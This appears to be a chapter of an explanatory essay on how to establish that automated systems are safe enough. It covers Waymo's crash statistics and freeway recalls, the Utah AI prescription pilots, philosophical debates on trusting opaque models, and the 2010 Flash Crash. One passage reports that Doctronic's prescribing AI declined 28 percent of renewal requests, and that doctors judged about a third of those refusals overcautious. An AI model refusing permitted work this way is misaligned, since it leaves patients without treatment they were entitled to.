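Waymo estimates how often people crash by starting with police crash records and mileage data from the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, counting crashes would give a rate of one per 200 miles, even though each driver crashed after 100.

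Federal researchers estimate that police never hear of 32 percent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. It also gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since crowded streets have more crashes.

The result is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for Waymo. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 1,024 such crashes over the whole distance, but they had 183. The count includes every crash involving a Waymo car in which anyone was hurt, regardless of fault. The reduction was only 48 percent for front-to-rear collisions, which made up nearly half of the 183, and 96 percent for crashes at intersections.

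Luck could have moved a count of 183 by about 27 in either direction, which puts the reduction between roughly 79 and 85 percent. The estimate for human drivers is a bigger source of doubt, but even if Waymo had made no allowance for unreported crashes, the expected number would fall to about 700 and the reduction would still be 74 percent. The reduction also varies between cities by more than luck can explain, from 65 percent in Los Angeles to 90 percent in San Francisco, so the overall 82 percent depends partly on where the cars drove.

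Waymo's own researchers did this analysis, published the method in peer-reviewed journals and posted the data for anyone to download. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, published an outside study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies have had to report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention to the police. The researchers therefore reviewed 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and kept only the 22 percent that a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers.

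The agreement between 81 and 82 percent is reassuring, but the two studies are not fully independent. Both rely on crash reports that Waymo files and mileage that it discloses voluntarily. Hiding a crash would be risky because federal law requires the reports and the regulator can investigate. The mileage figures had no such safeguards during the study. IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company because none had disclosed its driverless miles.

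The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) raised another difficulty with the IIHS study. Robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are there to be injured in a crash. Waymo accepts that this accounts for part of the benefit, but reasonably points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed also fell by 82 percent. The company also cites a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Its cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than recent car models, so newer vehicles do not explain much of the difference.

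The comparison supports the claim that replacing average driving with Waymo's would reduce injuries on these streets. Because it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, it does not show that the robotaxi drives better than a careful, sober driver.

### Too few miles to count deaths

Waymo's cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than Waymo expected from human drivers over the same distance, about 3 instead of 58. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison. The simple rule supports this, because even 271.3 million miles without a death would show only that the rate is below 1.10 per 100 million miles, slightly above the 1.09 in Kalra and Paddock's example. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark is also a poor match for Waymo's driving, since it covers the whole country and includes freeways, trucks and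 motorcycles.

The fall in serious injuries makes it unlikely that Waymo's cars kill more often than people do on the same streets, but it does not rule out a rare kind of failure that is usually fatal. To study fatal crashes, Waymo reconstructed ones between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for crashes that people cause, but a simulation of past human crashes cannot include mistakes that only a machine would make.

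### Closed lanes

The 3/n rule assumes that every trial is alike, but Waymo's miles differ, if only because the company keeps changing the software. Waymo pools all versions in its comparison because splitting them would leave too few miles for each. Researchers do the same when they study automatic braking across many manufacturers, and pooling is a fair way to measure a technology's average effect. But an update can introduce a fault that no earlier version had, and the miles driven before the update are no evidence against that fault.

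New roads are a larger problem. Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in November 2025. Before the launch, its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said that on freeways "the edge cases are different" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Engineering director Pierre Kreitmann mentioned higher speeds, construction and police activity.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes how the company's driverless cars entered closed construction zones. In April, six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. A company committee restricted freeway driving until staff had improved how the cars handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. The software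 had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given more weight to avoiding some other hazard. Waymo then stopped freeway driving, updated the software, began to resume on 25 June, and recalled 3,871 vehicles.

The update did not solve the problem. Waymo recorded eight more cases of cars entering closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which draws on the company's filings. On 5 November three cars drove into a construction zone on Route 101. The next day a car in San Francisco tried to get past highway patrol vehicles deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo narrowed the conditions under which its cars could use freeways, but on 9 November three more entered a coned-off area.

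California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed its ban on 11 November. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the DMV's spokesman cited "recurring incursions" into zones where workers and equipment were present. Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere.

None of these eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have worsened Waymo's crash record even if its comparison had included freeways. The regulator acted on near misses, which is sensible when the next one could involve a road crew. It is harder to say whether the ban will reduce injuries overall, because some passengers will presumably travel the same freeways with human drivers, and Waymo has driven too few freeway miles to compare its safety with theirs.

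The right measure for testing the repair is the number of lane closures the updated cars have met, not the miles they have driven, because most freeway miles contain no closed lane. If the cars had handled 300 closures in a row correctly, Waymo could claim only that they fail at fewer than 1 in 100. To claim fewer than 1 in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 closures in a row without a failure. Many of those would have to be staged or simulated, and someone would have to judge whether they resembled real roadworks.

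Waymo has also had trouble fixing how its cars behave around school buses. In December 2025 it recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while the bus's lights were still flashing. Austin's school district had listed 19 violations, at least five of them after the company said it had fixed the fault, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations under review came after the update.

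Some conditions that affect many cars at once are so rare that they hardly appear in a driving record. In December 2025 a substation fire cut the power to much of San Francisco and put out its traffic lights. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead signal as an all-way stop, but many stopped and called for remote help, which could not keep up with the requests. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, summarising an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports almost 1,600 stops of two minutes or more that day. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

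Human drivers confused by a blackout make different mistakes, but Waymo's cars can all make the same one. They share their software, so their trials lack the independence that the 3/n rule requires. A million miles driven by a thousand cars on ordinary days are weak evidence of how the cars will perform when all thousand meet the same surprise. A crash count would also leave out delays to ambulances.

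### A billion hours without a catastrophe

Aircraft makers face a much harder version of the problem. Regulators expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this by testing would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 300 years for a thousand aircraft flying without a break.

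For comparison, human drivers averaging 25 miles per hour would cause about 270 deaths in a billion hours at the fatality rate Kalra and Paddock used. Whether a driverless car is as safe as a human driver is therefore unusually easy to test, but the test still takes hundreds of millions of miles.

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, of NASA, argued that no statistical method avoids the difficulty for software on which lives depend. One proposed method was to have separate teams write versions of the same program, then have the versions vote on the output. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both should fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion. Testing can establish each version's failure rate, but the joint rate also depends on whether the failures are independent. If just one in a thousand of the first version's failures coincides with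 a failure of the second, they fail together once in 100 million hours, ten times more often than the limit of once in a billion. To rule that out by experiment, engineers would have to test the pair for as long as they would have tested a single program. Experiments had already found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, as some of Lean's checkers later did.

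Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by asking what a reasonable person should believe after a clean test. Suppose she starts out with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the chance that the system survives another s hours is

t/(t + s)

When s equals t, this is one half, so a program that has run for a million hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another million. It has about one chance in a thousand of lasting a billion. Anyone who expects it to last a billion hours after such a test must have had strong reasons to expect that beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible reasons, including careful development, experience with similar systems, backup components and mathematical proof. They thought each was worth having, but that none could support a figure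 thousands of times beyond what testing had shown.

In practice, the aviation industry relies on careful development. Its software standard, DO-178C, requires engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise it. For the most critical software, someone other than the author must do many of the checks. Regulators accept this evidence without asking for a failure probability for the software itself. But most of this evidence concerns whether the software meets its specification, so a faulty specification can get through. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after flight-control software, working as specified, acted on a bad sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

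This approach is hard to apply to a neural network, which has no line of code for "recognise a traffic cone" that an engineer could trace to a requirement. For safety-critical tasks, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis would require a failure rate of about one in 100 million hours. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2026) considers that rate impossible to achieve at present with AI components. A driving record could not demonstrate it soon either, because at 25 miles per hour Waymo's 271 million miles amount to about 11 million hours, and the rule calls for 300 million.

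### The safety case

Since neither a record nor a proof is enough, engineers combine what evidence they have in a *safety case*, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They divide that main claim into narrower claims and support each with evidence. A critic can then dispute a piece of evidence, or accept the evidence and deny that the claim follows.

Waymo's main claim is that its driverless service presents no unreasonable risk. The company divides the possible hazards into groups covering the vehicle, its driving behaviour and the operation around it. It sets criteria for each group and tests every candidate version of the software against them before release. In its safety case, Waymo explains why those methods and criteria are the right ones. It then uses data from the road to check whether that argument was sound. Waymo states explicitly that the 82 percent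 reduction does not by itself establish that the cars are "safe enough".

The freeway recall shows how such an argument can fail. After the May incidents, Waymo had grounds to claim that its cars would stay out of construction zones. The updated software recognised the zones better and gave them a higher priority, and staff had improved how they identified planned closures. A critic could have accepted all this and still asked about unplanned closures, such as patrol cars slowing traffic on short notice, which the car in San Francisco encountered on 6 November.

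Another recall concerns how Waymo cars respond to hand signals. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* and Tiền Phong report that on 8 May a Waymo car obeyed a police officer's signal to stop at an intersection. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, and the car drove on and hit another vehicle. A test in which the officer stayed visible would have supported the claim that the car follows hand signals, but would not have tested the assumption that it continues to obey a signal after losing sight of the person who gave it.

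The obvious weakness of a safety case is that the party who wants approval usually writes it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. Those who prepared it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. Waymo's good record could encourage the same complacency. A safety case is useful only if someone with enough time, access and incentive tries to find flaws in it.

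### Who has to report and recall

Rules that California adopted in April 2026 require a manufacturer to prepare a structured safety case before it can offer driverless rides commercially. It must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). That mileage proves very little by itself, because 50,000 miles without an injury crash would show only that the rate is below 60 per million miles, which is about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's cities. Nearly all the assurance has to come from the safety case and the people at the DMV who review it.

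The same rules require companies to report their mileage, which should let researchers calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors too. Police can issue a notice to the manufacturer when one of its cars breaks a traffic law. With nobody at the wheel, no human supervisor can take the blame for the automation's mistake.

Federal rules require companies to report crashes to NHTSA. Companies must also notify the agency when they learn of a defect and decide "in good faith" that it affects safety, according to the statute quoted in NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. They must do so even if they have already repaired every car. A recall of this kind is mainly a public admission of the defect, since Waymo owns its fleet and sends out the repair as a software update.

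The company first decides internally whether to make that admission. In the freeway case, Waymo's Field Safety Committee reviewed the incidents, and its Safety Board asked for more information on 1 June and decided on a recall a week later. NHTSA's published report identifies these committees but none of their members. The agency does have a named contact at Waymo, Matthew Schwall, to whom NHTSA (2026) addressed its letter about another recall, over cars that drove into standing water. So the company answers publicly for its software, but an outsider cannot tell who judged that the cars were ready to return to the freeway in June.

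On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall of 4,488 vehicles over the closed lanes. It had no permanent repair and was keeping its cars off freeways for the time being. In California, it can't return them to freeways without the DMV's approval. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and will review it before deciding whether to let them back.

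## Prescriptions issued by AI in Utah

California withdrew a permission after Waymo's cars made mistakes on the freeway. Utah instead started with strict oversight of AI that prescribes medicine. Doctors check every prescription at first, and check fewer once the system has built up a record.

Doctronic, a telehealth company, uses AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written, and Nolla Health uses it to issue new ones for acne. Utah law normally lets only licensed people do either of these things, but the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign an agreement that suspends particular rules for one company for a year. The Utah Department of Commerce stresses that such an agreement is not an endorsement of the technology.

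To renew a prescription with Doctronic, patients prove their identity and photograph the old label or pill bottle. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), the software then checks a shared database for a newer prescription and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent health changes. It approves the renewal if the answers fit clinical guidelines, and otherwise passes the case to a doctor. The company excluded controlled substances and injections, but its original list of about 190 drugs included apixaban and rivaroxaban, blood thinners that can cause dangerous bleeding.

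Nolla's pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, carries less risk. It covers eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). Patients fill in a medical history and scan their face with a phone. The software scores the acne, then uses the score and the patient's health details to pick a treatment. Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* adds that the pilot accepts only adults with mild-to-moderate acne and excludes, among others, anyone who is pregnant or has a weakened immune system.

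### What each stage of review can detect

Both companies plan to withdraw their doctors in stages. The table combines the Doctronic agreement with Nolla's plan, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes. The last column uses the 3/n rule to calculate an upper limit on the error rate if doctors have found no errors so far.

| Patients | Doctors' review | Limit after a clean record |
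|---|---|---|
| Nolla, first 100 | Two doctors approve each prescription before it goes out | 3% |
| Nolla, up to 500 | A doctor reviews each one afterwards, at least weekly | 0.6% |
| Nolla, later | A doctor reviews at least 10% each month | Depends on volume |
| Doctronic, first 250 | A doctor approves each renewal before it goes out | 1.2% |
| Doctronic, next 1,000 | A doctor reviews each one afterwards | 0.24% |
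| Doctronic, later | Doctors review 5–10% each month | Depends on volume |

The early limits are loose, since a system that gets one prescription in 100 wrong has a 37 percent chance of completing Nolla's first stage without an error. The limits also assume that doctors recognise every error, but people who see a machine's answer first tend to go along with it. If doctors overlook one error in three, 100 reviews that find no errors only rule out error rates above 4.5 percent. Nolla's second doctor helps if the two doctors miss different errors, but both presumably work from the same photographs and medical history.

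To move on, Nolla must reach 95 percent agreement with the doctors, have no serious adverse events and get written approval from the state. A system whose true agreement rate was only 93 percent would still have about a three in ten chance of agreeing with the doctors in at least 95 of 100 cases.

In the second stage, doctors still review every prescription, but the patient may have started treatment by then. At an error rate of 1 percent, about four of those 400 patients would receive a wrong prescription before a doctor reviewed it.

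Monthly sampling is much weaker. Suppose Nolla issues 200 prescriptions a month and a doctor reviews 20 of them. If 1 percent are wrong, the chance that the sample includes at least one error is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

The first two stages last at least 12 weeks, which leaves about nine months of the pilot, and over that time the chance rises to 84 percent. By then about 18 patients would have received a wrong prescription, and the doctors would have seen about two of those prescriptions. Nolla also has a doctor review every case that involves a side effect or has been escalated, which catches errors that somebody has already noticed.

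### Errors in unusual patients

All these figures describe an average patient. Suppose one patient in 500 has a condition that makes a drug unsafe, and the software always misses it. The overall error rate would be 0.2 percent, and there is a 37 percent chance that none of the first 500 patients would have the condition. In that case, the doctors could report 500 correct prescriptions, and the next patient with the condition would still get the wrong drug.

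To show that the software fails fewer than 3 percent of patients with a particular condition, doctors would have to review 100 of those patients without finding an error. If one in 500 patients has the condition, finding 100 means treating about 50,000 people. Writing test cases about the condition takes far less work, but someone has to think of the condition first.

Doctronic has the same difficulty with its drugs, since 250 patients across 190 drugs averages little more than one patient per drug. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. That would be a much stronger test, but the agreement refers only to the first 250 patients.

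In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, described a renewal that isn't routine, in which a patient mentions a headache or a rash and the clinician has to work out whether the drug caused it. Doctronic's reviewers judge the information that the AI has gathered, so they can catch a mistake about the rash only if the AI asked a question that brought it up. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record, which could reveal some of what the questions miss.

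### Doctronic's first results

Doctronic's pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When they did not agree, they asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. Either the first or the second doctor accepted 97 percent of the recommendations.

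The higher figure is biased in the system's favor because the second doctor saw only cases in which the first had hesitated. That second review could turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. The difference between the two figures matters for a target like Nolla's 95 percent, which a score of 97 would meet and a score of 91 would not. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review.

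The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, lists no serious safety incidents. Little of this can be attributed to the AI, because a licensed practitioner had authorised every renewal. Outside testers who posed as hostile users had found possible weaknesses, and the office had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited.

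Review in the next phase may also be weaker than the agreement requires. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will have a 10 percent sample of cases checked, but the agreement calls for a review of all the next 1,000 patients. On their own, 100 reviews that found no errors would support an upper limit of 3 percent on the error rate, while 1,000 would support a limit of 0.3 percent.

Nolla's pilot is too new to have results. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* reports the company's own figure of more than 96 percent agreement with doctors in internal tests.

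### A clinician's name on the prescription

Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026) reports that Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs the Utah Medical Licensing Board, asked who would be liable if a refill went wrong. The agreements mostly put liability on the companies. Doctronic is "fully responsible" for operating and monitoring its system, and harmed patients can still sue the company. Becker's Hospital Review adds that Doctronic's malpractice insurance holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm.

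A doctor who prescribes badly can be sued and can also lose their licence, but the agreements leave a gap in professional discipline. A clinician's name will appear on each of Nolla's prescriptions, although no person writes them. In Doctronic's case, the state has promised not to discipline clinicians who were only the named prescriber for a renewal and had no contact with the patient. This is fair to the clinicians, because they made no decision. However, the person named on the prescription may be unable to explain it, so a patient who wants an explanation has to get one from the company.

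Doctronic must report to the state every month how many requests its AI accepted and refused, how often doctors agreed, and any complaint or harm it learns of. Nolla must report adverse events within 24 hours. Neither can report harm it doesn't hear about, and a patient who ends up in an emergency room may not think to report it in the app.

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it was made, and urged the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) pointed out in its reply that a physician was still approving every renewal. The state kept the pilot but dropped two drugs. Nolla met the board before its pilot began, and HealthDay reports that a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. This oversight makes Nolla's figures on how often physicians agree with its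 AI easier to believe than figures a company produces alone.

### Computational reliabilism

If Nolla scores photographs with a neural network, as most such software does, nobody can fully explain why one face got a higher score than another. The philosopher Juan Durán thinks a patient can be justified in relying on the result anyway. His theory, computational reliabilism, adapts Alvin Goldman's idea from 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Durán and Nico Formanek applied it to computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018), and Durán later extended it to machine learning. In outline:

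If a person believes *p* because of an algorithm's output, and the algorithm is reliable, then the person is justified in believing *p*.

Here *p* might be "this cream is suitable for me". An algorithm is reliable if it gives correct results most of the time for some reason other than luck.

The definition does not require anyone to follow the algorithm's steps, so opacity does not prevent justification. Durán and the ethicist Karin Jongsma also argued, in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), that using more software to remove opacity only moves the problem. A program that explains another program's output is itself an algorithm, so people need a reason to trust its explanations, and eventually they have to rely on a method because it works.

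Taken strictly, the definition would justify a patient's belief even if nobody had ever tested the algorithm, provided it was in fact reliable. A regulator has to find out whether it is, and for that purpose Durán describes three types of *reliability indicator*:

- Technical performance covers measures such as accuracy on test cases. Doctronic's 91 percent agreement is an example, as are the results of the hostile testing.
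- Scientific practice concerns whether the developers used sound knowledge, methods and data. Doctronic's use of clinical guidelines belongs here.
- The social construction of reliability is the process by which competent people examine a system, argue about it and come to accept or reject it. The licensing board's dispute with the state was part of that process.

The indicators can conflict, and Durán gives no formula for weighing them. Doctronic could work from established guidelines and had a small amount of performance data, but a licensing board wanted the pilot suspended. Sensible regulators who accepted all of these facts could still disagree about whether to reduce the doctors' oversight.

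### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people often use opaque models when they don't have to. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she argued that a model simple enough to read is often just as accurate as an opaque one. One of her examples predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. This is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that some American courts use.

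A readable model would suit part of Nolla's task. Once the acne has a score, software could choose among eight creams by following a table that any dermatologist could check. Scoring the photographs this way is harder, because a single pixel has no medical meaning. Rudin's group has also built readable models for images, but her claim about accuracy is strongest for data such as ages and test results, where each value means something by itself.

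Reading a model can also reveal an error that doesn't show up in its accuracy record. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes how researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One readable model contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well, but using the rule to send such patients home could have killed them. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it because they feared it had learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see.

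The record measured how asthmatic patients fared in intensive care, but the hospitals needed to know how they would fare at home. A reliabilist can therefore reply that the record came from the wrong situation. However, the researchers discovered the mismatch by reading a model, and more testing on the same data would have confirmed the rule.

As a compromise, developers often keep the opaque model and add a *post-hoc explanation*, a separate account of why the model gave its answer. Rudin objected that such an account must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead.

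Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether these explanations help clinicians notice a bad model. They asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians' accuracy was 73 percent without AI. A sound model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when the clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Other models were deliberately biased, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Explanations gave the clinicians little protection against these models, which lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

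### What a patient can ask to know

Patients may be owed more than accuracy. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Patient-Centered Decision-Making* (2021) that doctors who rely on an opaque system cannot give patients the information they need to take part in decisions. Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation*, added that people need explanations to defend their own interests, for instance by showing that a decision rests on a mistake. If Doctronic refuses a renewal because it misread a label, the patient needs to know that reason to correct the error.

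These objections are good, but answering them doesn't require anyone to understand the network. The patient needs facts about the drug and their own case. A doctor can explain why a gel suits moderate acne and what side effects to expect, regardless of how the software chose it. The agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision point and to let patients ask for a human doctor at any stage. A patient can check a logged fact, such as the dose the software read from a label, against the bottle. The AI's own account of its reasoning deserves less weight because it is another post-hoc explanation.

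### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors have often used treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, and nobody is yet sure how lithium steadies mood. London thinks careful testing is a better guide than a plausible mechanism, because such mechanisms have often misled doctors.

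Flecainide, a drug on Doctronic's original list, suppresses irregular heartbeats. Such beats are a sign of danger after a heart attack, so doctors expected that suppressing them would save lives. In a trial that began in the 1980s, 755 heart-attack survivors took flecainide or a similar drug, and 743 took a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 people in the drug group had died, compared with 26 in the placebo group. Doctors still prescribe flecainide, but for other patients.

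London's argument supports opaque AI only when someone has tested it about as rigorously as a drug. The Utah pilots do not meet that standard because they check the AI's decisions against doctors' opinions and have no comparison group of patients receiving usual care from doctors.

A Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening came much closer. Jessie Gommers, Kristina Lång and colleagues published its main results in 2026. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, a neural network first scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. Two radiologists then read each examination with the highest score, and one read each of the others. These radiologists could see the AI's results.

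The researchers then tracked how many women developed *interval cancers*, which appear after a clear screening and before the next one is due. This measures what happened to patients rather than whether the AI agreed with anyone. There were 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among 52,872 in the standard group, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000. The difference could be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to show that the AI group did not do much worse, and the results ruled out an increase of more than 18 percent, just inside the 20 percent limit set beforehand.

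Screening also found more cancers in the AI group, 338 compared with 262, with 44 percent fewer readings by radiologists. The false-alarm rate was almost the same, at 1.5 and 1.4 percent. This is strong evidence for relying in this way on a system that nobody can fully explain. It does not support removing radiologists altogether, because at least one still read every mammogram.

### Reliable for which patients?

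Doctronic's application to Utah cited a study, co-written by both of the company's founders, in which its AI and human clinicians chose matching treatment plans in 99.2 percent of 500 cases. Those cases were urgent-care visits, usually for a new complaint, so the figure is weak evidence about renewals, which usually involve a long-term illness and several drugs taken together.

The percentage is also less impressive than it looks. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81 percent of cases and differed in the other 95. At most four treatment plans failed to match, so in at least 91 of those 95 cases the plans counted as matching even though the diagnoses differed. Either the patients would have received much the same treatment under both diagnoses, or the study defined a match generously.

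Philosophers call the general form of this difficulty the *generality problem*, which Earl Conee and Richard Feldman used to argue against reliabilism in 1998. Any single output belongs to many classes. When Doctronic's AI renews apixaban for a woman of 80 with failing kidneys, the decision belongs with all its renewals, with its renewals of blood thinners, and with its renewals for patients with kidney disease. The AI may be right 97 percent of the time in the widest class and far less often in the narrowest. Computational reliabilism needs a way to choose among these rates. The sensible choice is the rate for the narrowest class defined by differences that could matter medically, but narrower classes contain fewer cases to measure.

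A model that is reliable in some hospitals can also be unreliable in others. Epic, a large American supplier of medical records software, sold hospitals a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. It missed 67 percent of the patients who had sepsis, although it raised alerts in 18 percent of all stays. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, while Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83.

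The software in Utah may also change. In Doctronic's first five months, the AI declined 28 percent of renewal requests, and reviewing doctors thought it had been too cautious in 31 percent of those cases. Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients who went without a renewal for no good reason. But the earlier version would have declined all the additional requests, so the 91 percent agreement on its approvals doesn't cover them. Doctors would need to review a new set of those cases before the renewals went out.

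## The 2010 Flash Crash and systems made of other systems

Each of the Utah pilots involves one program with one owner, so the state knows whom to ask when the program changes. A stock market is harder to check, because thousands of programs trade in it, owned by rival firms that change them without telling one another. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Investigators did not blame a faulty program.

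### What happened on 6 May

In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures. Their staffs spent nearly five months reconstructing the crash for *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The commissioners expressed no view on the conclusions.

Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the waiting buy orders for E-mini contracts had shrunk by more than half since the morning. An E-mini is a futures contract, then worth about $55,000, whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis to protect themselves against a fall in prices.

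At 2:32 a fund company began selling 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to keep its sales at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts sold. The sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, when the company also took price and time into account, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

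The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much. They soon wanted to sell what they had bought, and often sold it to one another. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. This trading raised the volume without bringing in buyers who wanted to keep the contracts, and the fund company's program sold faster when volume rose.

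A simple model shows how far this could go. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands k times within a minute, counting the first sale. It then adds k to the volume, and the program sells 0.09k more contracts in the next minute. The sales sustain themselves if

0.09k ≥ 1, or k ≥ 11.1

Even if k were only 5, each contract sold would bring forward the sale of almost half of another. The total was fixed at 75,000 contracts, so the feedback could affect only the speed of the sale. A minimum price in the program's instructions would have interrupted the sale.

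Other firms practise *arbitrage*, which means buying something in one market and selling it, or something equivalent, at a higher price in another. They bought the falling E-minis and sold shares, or units of SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, which pushed down prices in the stock market too. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-minis remained, less than 1 percent of the morning's level. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system then automatically paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise.

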